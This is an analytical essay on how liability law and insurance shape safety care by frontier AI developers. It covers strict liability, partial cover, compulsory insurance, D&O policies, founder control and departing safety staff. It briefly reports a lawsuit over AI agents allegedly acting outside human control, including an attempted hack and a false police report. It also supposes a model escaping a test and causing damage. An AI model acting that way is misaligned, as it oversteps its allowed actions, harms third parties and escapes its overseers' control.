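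Some cases would not settle the cost of accidents even if the plaintiffs won. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of four nonprofit groups. The groups cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted outside human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They seek court orders rather than damages. Such an order could make the companies safer, but an insurer couldn't use it to estimate how much a future victim might receive.

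The insurer also has to set its price before it knows what standard of care a court will apply. A court may not rule on a 2026 accident until 2030, and by then precautions that few developers take today may seem obvious. The insurer will probably add something to every developer's premium for this uncertainty, and a careful developer can do little to reduce that part.

### What governments and developers propose

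The Trump administration has relied on existing liability law rather than new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider liability law more effective. But Eastland found few precedents on how careful developers have to be, or on who pays when both the developer and a customer shaped what the model did. Under this policy, developers face the kind of uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell analysed, and nobody can be sure whether it makes them more or less careful.

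In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for the developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text or moved the proposal forward by late October, according to *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026).

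A duty like this would establish that developers owe some care, but not by itself how much, because a company could aim to prevent a catastrophe and still spend either $6 million or $10 million on it. The effect on insurance would depend on details the senators have not yet published, above all whether injured people could sue under the new duty and whether they would keep their existing rights under state law.

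Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits could improve care even if the standard stayed vague. Suppose they raised the chances of liability in the last row of the table from 40, 35 and 30 percent to 80, 75 and 70 percent. The developer's costs would become $16 million, $13.5 million and $15.6 million, so it would choose medium care. But if developers are already taking too much care to avoid lawsuits, easier lawsuits could add to the waste.

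Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June policy framework that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability under state law. It also opposed overriding people's right to sue under ordinary state law. These positions would preserve a developer's reason to take precautions that the federal rules don't require. But the framework leaves courts to decide how much care is enough. Liability is also not among the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November.

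Developers may want clearer rules even if those rules are stricter. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to disapprove of a company's efforts, and that the company gains little by adjusting those efforts slightly. They add that large, well-advised companies will sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Insurers have similar reasons to prefer clear rules, since they can then check whether a customer complies instead of having to predict what a jury will think.

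### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Strict liability would avoid the question of how careful a developer should have been. The developer in the table would pay for all the harm it caused, including harm from careful releases, which it would not have to pay for under negligence. Its costs would then match society's costs in the third row, so it would choose medium care. Paperwork that only made it look careful would no longer save it money.

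Weil and Trout both favour forms of strict liability for frontier AI. Weil would have courts treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Under negligence, a victim usually has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for some dangers of advanced AI nobody yet knows of one that works. Trout's narrower proposal, based on nuclear law, would make the developer alone strictly liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and require it to carry insurance. Victims would then not need to work out whether the developer or one of its customers was to blame.

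Strict liability would make a developer pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Critics worry that this could stop releases that mostly benefit other people, like the rare-disease model described earlier. Trout's version reduces this problem by leaving everyday harms under ordinary law.

Strict liability can also make other people less careful. A hospital might spend less time checking an AI system's advice if it knew the developer would pay for every mistake the system made. Courts can reduce the award when a victim was careless, but Calfee and Craswell show that such a defence also weakens the injurer's incentive to take care, because it gives the injurer another way to avoid paying. It would also require courts to judge how careful the hospital was, even though strict liability spares them from judging the developer's care.

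Proving causation would probably be a bigger obstacle. Suppose someone plans an attack with help from two companies' chatbots and several websites. Victims would still have to show that one developer's model made a difference, and the developer might answer that the attacker would have managed without it. If victims could prove causation only 30 percent of the time, regardless of how careful the developer was, the developer's costs in the example would be $6 million with low care and $9 million with medium care, so it would choose low care, as it did under lenient negligence. Strict liability would lead to medium care only if victims could prove causation at least 60 percent of the time.

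Better evidence would help under either rule. Danzon concluded that the one clearly useful reform would be to make courts more accurate without relying on the two sides to spend more on lawyers. For AI, that could mean requiring developers to keep logs of what their models did and having independent experts investigate serious accidents. The logs would help show what caused an accident, and the investigations would gradually give courts and insurers a shared record of which precautions were worth taking.

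Strict liability would also make insurers more important. A developer taking medium care expects to pay $3.5 million in damages if courts apply negligence leniently, but $10 million under strict liability, so it has much more to insure. If insurance covered all its damages, whether it still ran the evaluation programme would depend on how much doing so lowered its premium.

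## Does partial cover restore the incentive?

An insurer that cannot see how careful a developer is can still limit the developer's cover. A developer that must pay part of every judgment has some reason to prevent accidents even if its premium never changes, but it also keeps some of the risk it wanted to insure against. In Shavell's 1979 model, partial cover is generally the best compromise when care is hidden.

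Shavell later illustrated this with an injurer who has $150,000 and a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000. A $1,000 precaution would cut that chance to 7 percent. With full cover and a flat premium, the injurer skips the precaution, so the insurer has to charge $10,000. With only $60,000 of cover, the injurer would have to pay the other $40,000 after an accident. The precaution saves the injurer $1,200 in expected loss, so the injurer takes it, and the insurer can charge $4,200.

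Partial cover costs this person $8,000 on average, counting the premium, the precaution and the uninsured damages. That is $2,000 less than full cover. The person still has a 7 percent chance of losing $40,000, but on Shavell's assumption about how much people dislike risk, avoiding that chance would be worth only about $200. Someone who disliked risk more, or faced a much larger loss, might prefer full cover and take no precaution.

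Parra and Winter explain why the best amount of cover for a customer who dislikes risk is somewhere between none and full. A customer with full cover who gives up a little of it takes on almost no risk but gains a reason to be careful. A customer with no insurance who buys a little gets useful protection, and the insurer bears too small a share of the loss for the customer's carelessness to cost it much.

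### Keeping $600 million of the loss

The developer in the earlier example faces a 2 percent chance of a $1,000 million accident, and its $6 million evaluation programme would halve that chance. The programme prevents $10 million of expected harm, so with a flat premium the developer must bear at least 60 percent of the loss to break even on it, and the insurer can pay no more than $400 million. A developer that disliked risk would run the programme while bearing slightly less. Because the developer must run either the whole programme or none of it, reducing cover from 100 percent to 80 percent would not change its decision.

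With 40 percent cover, the developer pays $4 million for insurance and $6 million for the programme, and expects to pay $6 million in damages. The total is $16 million, compared with $20 million for full cover at a flat premium. The developer saves $4 million on average but takes on a 1 percent chance of paying $600 million. If it would pay more than $4 million to avoid that chance, it will buy full cover and skip the programme.

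If the premium responds even slightly to care, the developer can bear less of the loss and still have an incentive to take care. With half cover and a responsiveness of 0.2, the programme saves the developer $5 million in damages and $1 million in premiums, so it just breaks even. At a responsiveness of 0.4, the insurer could pay two-thirds of the loss and the programme would still break even.

### Deductibles, shares and limits

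How a policy divides a loss between the insurer and the developer determines which accidents the developer still has a reason to prevent. The table shows what a developer would pay under three simple policies, assuming it has enough money.

| Size of loss | Developer pays the first $50m | Developer pays 40% of every loss | Insurer pays the first $500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $20m | $8m | $0 |
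| $400m | $50m | $160m | $0 |
| $5,000m | $50m | $2,000m | $4,500m |

The deductible preserves the whole incentive to prevent a $20 million accident but only 1 percent of the incentive to prevent a $5,000 million one. The upper limit preserves more of the incentive for large accidents than for small ones. A shared percentage weakens the incentive equally for all three accidents, although a developer may be unable to pay 40 percent of a very large loss.

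Economic theory still favours deductibles in some cases. Parra and Winter describe a result by Bengt Holmström, who assumed that care changes the chance of an accident but not its severity. Under that assumption, making the customer pay more after a severe accident than after a moderate one exposes the customer to more risk without encouraging useful precautions, so the best policy has a deductible and pays everything above it. For the evaluation programme, that deductible would be $600 million, far larger than the one in the table.

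Holmström's result also assumes that the same care prevents accidents of every size. A frontier developer might prevent small losses by checking its software for bugs and prevent very large ones by securing its model weights. A $50 million deductible would give it much more incentive to check for bugs than to secure the weights.

Other precautions limit the damage after something goes wrong. Suppose a developer could pay for a team that shuts down a misbehaving model within an hour instead of a day, reducing a $400 million loss to $100 million. With a $50 million deductible, the developer pays $50 million either way, and the insurer gets the whole benefit. When care affects only the size of the loss, Parra and Winter find that the best policy covers small losses fully and leaves the customer with part of the large ones. They acknowledge that insurers don't sell policies like that. They conclude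 that deductibles are a poor way to encourage customers to limit damage.

*Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) gives bankruptcy law as another reason why upper limits are common. A company that would go bankrupt after a large enough loss has little reason to insure the part it would never have to pay. If the developer in the table had only $500 million, it would pay $500 million of the last loss, not $4,500 million, and victims would go without the rest.

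### Does a large company mind the risk?

Shavell's injurer dislikes risk, but a big company may not mind it. Trout treats companies as typically risk neutral. They still buy insurance, partly because insurers are good at handling claims and preventing losses. Parra and Winter similarly suggest that companies often buy insurance to get help managing risk.

For Anthropic, $600 million would be less than half a percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimated it had on hand. Bearing that much of a loss itself would be unpleasant but manageable. A smaller developer might have to sell itself or abandon its next model, so partial cover would leave it with a more serious risk. It could also find it harder to borrow.

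AI insurance is likely to be expensive as well. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. In the example, $400 million of cover would then cost $24 million to $40 million, although a developer that ran the programme would expect to claim only $4 million. The AI Frontiers proposal for catastrophe bonds assumes a similar markup, with developers paying 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year for protection against an expected annual loss of 2 percent. At these prices, a wealthy developer that doesn't mind risk would keep most of its risk even if moral hazard weren't a concern.

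Today's market covers only a small part of the loss from a large accident. A specialist AI policy that paid $50 million would leave a solvent developer to pay 95 percent of the $1,000 million loss. Even the disputed $300 million that OpenAI reportedly arranged would leave it to pay 70 percent. In both cases, the developer would run the programme even with a flat premium, because the programme would save it $9.5 million in expected damages in the first case and $7 million in the second.

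Exclusions leave the developer with still more of the loss. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurance cannot weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm that the policy excludes. The incentive is more likely to weaken for claims of, say, $20 million, which may exceed the deductible but fall well below the limit.

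### When the developer cannot pay

All of this assumes the developer can pay its part of the loss. A developer with $500 million in assets has at most $500 million to lose, so halving the chance of the $1,000 million accident saves it only $5 million. It would not spend $6 million on the programme even without insurance. No form of partial cover can fix this, because the developer cannot lose money it doesn't have.

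However, Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a lack of assets weakens care less under a well-run negligence system than under strict liability. If a developer that ran the programme owed nothing after an accident, running it would remove the developer's entire 2 percent chance of losing $500 million. The expected saving of $10 million would exceed the programme's $6 million cost. The developer needs $600 million at stake before it will run the programme under strict liability, but only $300 million under negligence. This advantage depends on courts recognising the programme as adequate care, which they may not do for frontier AI.

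A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also has less reason to insure. Without insurance or the programme, the developer with $500 million expects to lose $10 million. With full cover and a premium that depends on care, it would pay $10 million to the insurer and $6 million for the programme, or $16 million in total. Half of the cover would pay for harm the developer couldn't have compensated on its own, so it would probably buy full cover only if the law required it.

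Shavell found that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot. The table applies this to the developer with $500 million and adds a cheaper hypothetical programme, which costs $3 million and also halves the risk. The last row shows a law that requires cover only for the harm the developer cannot pay for itself.

| Insurance arrangement | Saving from halving the risk | Does it run the $6m programme? | Would it run a $3m programme? |
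|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | No | Yes |
| Compulsory full cover, premium depends on care | $10m | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory full cover, flat premium | $0 | No | No |
| Compulsory cover above its own assets, flat premium | About $4.9m | No | Yes |

With full cover and a flat premium, a law meant to make the developer safer would lead it to skip even the cheaper precaution. Insurance that covers only losses above the developer's own assets weakens the incentive much less, because an accident would still cost the developer everything it had. The developer would need about $510 million of this cover, because paying the premium would add about $10 million to the $500 million shortfall.

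That payment reduces the saving to $4.9 million. Shavell (2005) calls this effect "premium-related moral hazard". A company that has paid its premium has less left to lose. The effect is usually small but can matter when care costs nearly as much as it saves. In one of Shavell's examples, care costs 2.49 and saves an injurer with assets of 50 an expected 2.50. After paying nearly 4 for compulsory cover, the injurer would save only about 2.32 by taking care, so it would stop doing so.

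With cover above the developer's assets, the insurer would also need to pass back only about 22 percent of the fall in its expected claims for the developer to run the $6 million programme, compared with 60 percent under full cover. But an accident would bankrupt the developer, so its owners would have a reason to move money out of the company beforehand. Shavell notes that injurers can sometimes shield their assets in this way.

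### Premiums and the decision to operate

Compulsory insurance can improve decisions about whether to undertake a risky activity, even when it reduces the care taken. Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of harm. If the law requires a $1 billion policy, the company may skimp on inspections and staff training that the insurer can't see. But it has to pay for the plant's expected harm through the premium, so it will choose nuclear power over coal only if the savings exceed that cost.

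The same is true of a model release. Suppose the developer with $500 million expects to earn $15 million from a release that carries the original 2 percent risk. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $10 million in damages, so it goes ahead even though the expected harm is $20 million. If it had to pay a flat premium of $20 million for that release, it would cancel the release. The insurer would need to know about the release but not how carefully the developer had tested the model.

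A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. If the minimum were $600 million, every developer still in business would have enough at stake to run the programme. However, the rule would exclude the smaller developer even if its model were worth $100 million and it would have been careful. Shavell's 2005 article finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful companies are, but that either may be better when they can't. An asset requirement doesn't make any company less careful, while insurance lets more companies operate and charges them for the harm they may cause.

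Injurers who cannot afford the premium in advance may also have to give up a worthwhile activity. Shavell thinks this matters less for companies, which can borrow against future profits. The case for either requirement is weaker when only customers are at risk, because customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product. So compulsory cover is easier to justify for harm to outsiders than for a customer's lost files.

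### When uninsured developers take too little care

In 2025 Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. Many of the start-ups probably could not, and Trout was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since raised enough to pay that amount, but the damages from a $1 trillion catastrophe would still far exceed what it could pay. With $131 billion at stake in such a catastrophe, Anthropic would have a financial reason from liability to spend a dollar on a precaution only if that dollar prevented more than $7.60 of expected harm.

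Trout once considered this the main reason to make developers insure, but now thinks other problems matter more. Developers are racing for market share. Much of the benefit from their safety research goes to rivals, and one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all of them. Founders of young companies may also be too optimistic. An uninsured developer might therefore take much less care than the ideal company in Shavell's model, leaving room for an insurer to make it more careful.

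Trout's model has no numbers, but the earlier example can illustrate this. Suppose the developer's founders believe the chance of an accident is only 0.5 percent, a quarter of the true figure, and that the programme would halve it. They expect the programme to save $2.5 million, so without insurance they don't run it. An insurer that knows the true risk and passes back 70 percent of the saving would offer a $7 million discount, which is enough to persuade them to run it.

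If the insurer passed back only 20 percent, the discount would be $2 million, and insurance would weaken even these founders' incentive. In general, let b be the share of expected harm that an uninsured developer takes into account, q the share of each loss that the insurer pays and t premium responsiveness. If the developer takes the same view of the losses it keeps, its incentive with insurance is

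(1 − q)·b + q·t

This is larger than b whenever t is larger than b, whatever the amount of cover. Insurance therefore increases care if the insurer responds to risk more strongly than the developer would on its own. If t were 0.2, insurance would increase care by a developer that counted a tenth of the harm but not by one that counted half. Nobody has measured t or b for a frontier developer. Trout gives good reasons to think that b is below 1, but the case for compulsory insurance also needs evidence that t would be higher than b.

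### What governments could require

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier AI companies to insure against specified catastrophic risks, with a policy limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength and could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Trout contrasts this with requiring many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for ordinary accidents, which would mostly duplicate existing policies and do little to make companies more careful.

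Insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers share the risk through a joint pool if the developers refused. Either arrangement would probably have a monopoly, which could help with prevention because the insurer would keep the customers it paid to make safer. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz's observation that when an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor that didn't share the expense can offer that customer a lower price.

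Developers could not meet Trout's requirement with their own captive insurers. A developer that claims from its own captive still bears the loss, so this arrangement should not create moral hazard. But Trout sees the developer's own judgment as part of the problem, and a captive would do little to correct optimistic founders or pay for research that helps competitors. If captives were allowed, the largest companies would also insure themselves and leave smaller ones struggling to find cover.

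A $2 billion policy would cover the whole loss from the $1 billion accident unless it included a deductible or a shared percentage. A solvent developer that now bears 70 to 95 percent of that loss would bear none of it, and would run the programme only if its premium depended strongly on how much care it took. Trout lists cost-sharing among the tools insurers use against moral hazard, but the outline of the requirement doesn't specify any. For a company with $131 billion, the first $2 billion is also a small part of what it stands to lose in a $1 trillion catastrophe. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, research and requirements.

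Weil also wants compulsory insurance, but explicitly combines it with cost-sharing, so that developers still bear some of the losses. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models were safe. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Public oversight would address the extreme dangers that premiums don't account for.

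For those dangers, Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a model escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and the court concludes that the same lapse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court could add about $1 billion to the award. A developer such as Anthropic could pay $1 billion but not $1 trillion, so the threat would give it a reason to prevent a disaster too large for ordinary damages to deter. Some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them themselves.

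The court would need a defensible estimate of a probability that experts dispute, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award about tenfold. The threat of such an award would give developers another reason to hide near misses. Even with accurate estimates and honest reports, it would do little to prevent a catastrophe with no smaller incident before it.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require testing and incident reports directly. A rule that a developer must run the programme before release works whether the company has $500 million or $5 million, and it doesn't depend on an insurer offering the right discount. But Shavell points out that safety regulation is limited by the regulator's ability to devise it.

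Regulation alone would also allow too much activity, because a company that follows the rules doesn't have to pay for all the harm that remains. Suppose a regulator makes the developer with $500 million run the programme before a release that would earn it $13 million. The developer would spend $6 million on the programme and expect to lose another $5 million in damages, so it would go ahead, even though the programme and the remaining expected harm would together cost society $16 million. If it also had to buy full cover for $10 million, it would cancel the release. The insurer could charge that premium without observing the developer's care itself, as long as the regulator had made sure the programme took place.

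## Do liability costs reach the people who decide on safety?

In the examples so far, a developer compares the cost of a precaution with the damages or premiums it would save. In practice, managers and engineers make that comparison, and they seldom pay the damages or premiums themselves. A developer could save $10 million by running its evaluation programme and still skip it, because the person who would have to delay the launch gains little from the saving.

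### Who pays for an employee's mistake?

Suppose an engineer switches off a safeguard during a test, and the model damages another company's systems. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so the victim will sue the developer, which has far more money than the engineer. The developer or its liability insurer then pays.

If the victim also sues the engineer, the developer will usually cover the engineer's costs, which is called indemnification. California requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets companies indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith.

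Indemnification can protect individuals from liability costs almost completely, as it does for police officers. Americans often sue officers by name for violating their rights. Joanna Schwartz collected records from 44 large police agencies for *Police Indemnification* (2014). Between 2006 and 2011, plaintiffs won money in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers contributed in 0.41 percent of those cases and paid 0.02 percent of the $730 million total. Cities often paid even when they had disciplined or fired the officer. AI developers are private companies without police unions, so they might indemnify employees less generously, but they also compete hard for staff, which gives them a reason to offer this protection.

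### When companies pass the cost on

A company that pays for its employees' mistakes can still discipline them. Alan Sykes showed in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that if employees can afford the damages and can bargain easily with their employer, it makes no difference which of them the law holds liable, because the company will write contracts that give employees the right incentives either way. If employees can't afford the damages, making the company liable improves care as long as the company can see what they do. If it can't see what they do, the company in effect insures them at a premium that doesn't depend on how careful they are.

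Reinier Kraakman's *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984) explains why the law usually holds the company liable first. A company can often find and punish a careless employee more cheaply than a court can. Managers who faced large personal liability would demand higher pay, insurance or indemnification, so the company would bear much of the cost anyway.

But the harshest penalty a company can impose on an employee is often dismissal, which may be far too mild compared with the harm, as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1993. They argued that fines or prison for employees can therefore be useful even when the company is fully liable.

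Suppose an engineer's careful work cuts the chance of the $1,000 million accident by 1 percentage point, preventing $10 million of expected harm. If she would be dismissed after an accident and lose $2 million in future pay and unvested shares, her care saves her an expected $20,000. That saving falls to $10,000 if there is an even chance that she will have left before anyone traces the accident to her team. It falls to $1,000 if ten people also worked on the test and the developer can only guess whom to blame.

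Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A model has no salary or career to lose, so financial incentives have to work through the people who supervise it. Each of those people may be responsible for more work than they can check.

### What a safer launch is worth to an executive

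A company's losses reach its staff most directly through the shares they own. Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of an uninsured developer. If the evaluation programme prevents $10 million of expected damages, her shares gain $100,000. Her part of the programme's $6 million cost is $60,000, so she is $40,000 better off. If she had nothing else at stake, she would run the programme, because she gets the same small fraction of the benefits as of the costs.

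Executives usually have more at stake than their shares. Suppose the programme delays the launch by two months, and the delay lowers her chance of a promotion worth $1 million by 5 percentage points. That is an expected loss of $50,000, so she launches on time. If the company had full cover and its insurer passed back 70 percent of the saving, the company would gain only $1 million from the programme, and her shares would gain only $10,000. An even smaller drop in her chance of promotion would then be enough to make her launch on time.

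Most staff own far less than 1 percent of the company. The table shows what different people would gain if a $1.5 trillion company prevented $10 million of expected liability, before subtracting the cost of prevention.

| Person | Ownership | Gain without insurance | Gain with full cover and premium responsiveness of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1.4% | $140,000 | $28,000 |
| Executive | 1% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
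| Engineer with $2 million of shares | 0.00013% | About $13 | About $3 |
| Outside trustee with no shares | None | $0 | $0 |

These figures also assume that the share price reflects the lower risk. Investors see even less of a developer's safety work than insurers do, so the price may not rise when engineers fix a hidden fault. They can easily see a delayed launch, however. Anthropic told investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, EconoTimes reports. An executive who plans to sell her shares next year therefore has more reason to avoid a delay than to prevent an accident that might happen in five years.

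### Insurance for directors and officers

After a serious accident, victims may sue the developer for the harm, and shareholders may sue its directors and executives for misleading investors or neglecting their duties. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers the shareholder suits. It pays directors and executives when the company can't indemnify them, reimburses the company when it does, and often covers the company's own liability to investors. D&O policies usually exclude bodily injury and property damage, so they rarely pay accident victims.

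This insurance leaves directors with little to pay. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets in only 13 cases over 25 years. Lawsuits still took up directors' time and could damage their reputations.

D&O insurers could replace some of the lost incentive. According to The D&O Diary, law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith thought insurers might do this by charging badly run companies more, insisting on better management, or making defendants contribute more to a settlement when there was evidence of real wrongdoing.

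*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, by Baker and Griffith, gives a reason to expect insurers to monitor the companies they insure. Shareholders who own stock in many companies don't need D&O insurance to spread their risk, but they could benefit from an insurer that deterred managers from misconduct.

Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business, and found that insurers did almost no monitoring. Insurance Journal reported that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers neither required nor provided help with preventing losses, and let customers choose their own lawyers. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith partly blame the managers who buy the policies. The cover protects managers but shareholders pay for it, so managers have little reason to choose a demanding insurer.

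The evidence on whether riskier companies pay higher premiums is less clear. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith report that underwriters said they tried to charge riskier companies more and paid particular attention to a company's culture and its managers' character. But according to *Failed Governance* (2018), a review of their later book, Baker and Griffith found that premiums did not vary with risk. Underwriters may have tried to judge managers without changing the price enough to matter. An AI insurer could easily have the same problem, since it would also want to know whether managers listen to the safety team.

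*Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022) offers another explanation. If an insurer pays a $50 million claim, it can recover the money by raising the customer's premiums for several years. The payment then works like a loan, so preventing the claim saves the insurer little. Verstein proposes making companies change D&O insurers periodically, so that an insurer could not count on recovering its losses later and would have to judge the risk before selling the policy. This would be harder with frontier developers, because few insurers could take over and each would need time to learn how the company worked.

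D&O insurers may monitor companies more closely when a risk threatens the insurers too. *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2023) draws on interviews with insurance experts and concludes that some insurers have begun to monitor how companies manage climate risk, because climate change could threaten the insurance industry's finances. A severe AI accident could also produce many claims at once. But the interviews don't show that companies have changed their behaviour.

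### Does this insurance lead to riskier decisions?

Canada requires companies to disclose their D&O cover, so researchers can compare companies with more and less of it. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011), in *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes*, studied Canadian companies that bought other businesses. When companies with more D&O cover announced a purchase, their share prices did worse relative to the market. These companies also tended to pay higher prices and appeared to gain less from combining with the businesses they bought. Lin and colleagues read this as evidence of moral hazard.

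That may be right, but managers who were already planning reckless deals could have bought more insurance beforehand. A study of 72 American companies that went public between 1992 and 1996 suggests that this happens. John Chalmers, Larry Dann and Jarrad Harford found that companies with more D&O cover when they went public had worse share performance over the next three years. They suggested that managers bought more cover when they knew the shares were overpriced.

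Neither study measured harm to outsiders. A manager who overpays for a business hurts the company's own shareholders, who can sue. The studies are therefore only weak evidence about managers who release unsafe models, although D&O insurance could reduce the personal cost of both decisions.

A high premium could still be a useful warning if outsiders could see it. Baker and Griffith proposed making American companies disclose what they pay for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus mentions rising D&O costs. The rise alone is weak evidence about the company's safety, because D&O insurance usually costs more once a company is publicly traded and its shareholders can sue over their shares. Comparing Anthropic's D&O costs with those of another newly listed company of similar size would be more informative.

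### Who can discipline a founder?

The people with the most influence over frontier developers are often the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that its seven co-founders own, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The share pays no dividends. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and keep a say in how the special share votes. Anthropic warned investors that this structure may make it hard for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

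So if shareholders bore a $5 billion judgment, they could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out. That protection also lets the founders delay a dangerous model that shareholders want to launch, and whether founder control improves safety therefore depends on what the founders want.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they don't gain financially from a lower premium or a successful launch. They could choose directors who would remove a careless chief executive. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

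The founders' shares give them a general interest in the company's success. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, calculates that each owns 1.4 to 1.5 percent, worth roughly $21 billion to $30 billion at the valuations reported before the listing. Each would lose all of it if a disaster destroyed the company. But if a delay lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by 0.1 percent, a founder with 1.4 percent would lose $21 million on paper, 150 times the $140,000 that founder would save if the company avoided $10 million in damages. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which may make them care less about either amount.

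*Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some of the stock awarded to Dario and Daniela Amodei depends on their staying at the company, and some depends on the listing. Neither condition depends on safety. Stock they receive over several years gives them a reason to care about accidents in that period, but they also gain from fast growth.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation oversees the business. Fried told Fortune (2026) that state attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and that it can veto decisions on safety grounds. Fried worried that OpenAI might ask to change this arrangement if it got in the way of selling shares. A veto can stop a launch without making anyone pay for an accident, so it can work even if executives don't personally bear liability costs, though the foundation has to know what the company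 is about to do.

### Directors' duty to look for danger

Delaware law gives directors some duty to learn about serious problems at their company. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, shareholders can hold directors liable if they "utterly fail" to set up a system for reporting such problems, or if they ignore its warnings in bad faith. Abrams (2025) discusses how such claims could arise when companies use AI without checking for copyright infringement. The same duty could apply to an AI developer's safety risks.

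The standard is hard to meet, but courts have applied it to physical safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. A frontier developer could avoid that mistake by having its board review safety reports every quarter, even if the directors did little with them.

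Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over their responsibility for safety after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, so the directors paid none of it themselves. Delaware doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for damages they owe the company, but it does let the company buy insurance to cover those damages.

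Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. A person injured by a model would have to bring an ordinary liability claim instead.

### What departing staff can tell an insurer

Employees often know about weak precautions long before a director or underwriter does. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, called Coxon "correct" (Rozen, 2026, "Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings"). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports,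 October 2026, "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..."). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

An insurer should take such departures seriously. People who resign usually give up unvested shares, so they have less reason to exaggerate than a company describing its own safety programme. Robinson had also worked on the documents an underwriter would read.

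But insurers would find it hard to set a premium based on a resignation. Coxon criticised two developers, so his warning doesn't show which is safer. Broad complaints about culture also don't identify a precaution that an insurer could require. Thousands of colleagues stayed, some because they disagreed and some, like Hubinger, despite sharing the concern. An underwriter could learn more by asking former staff specific questions, such as whether managers had ever overruled the safety team before a launch.

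Staff can answer only if they are free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public. An insurer could require a developer to let current and former safety staff speak to it in confidence.

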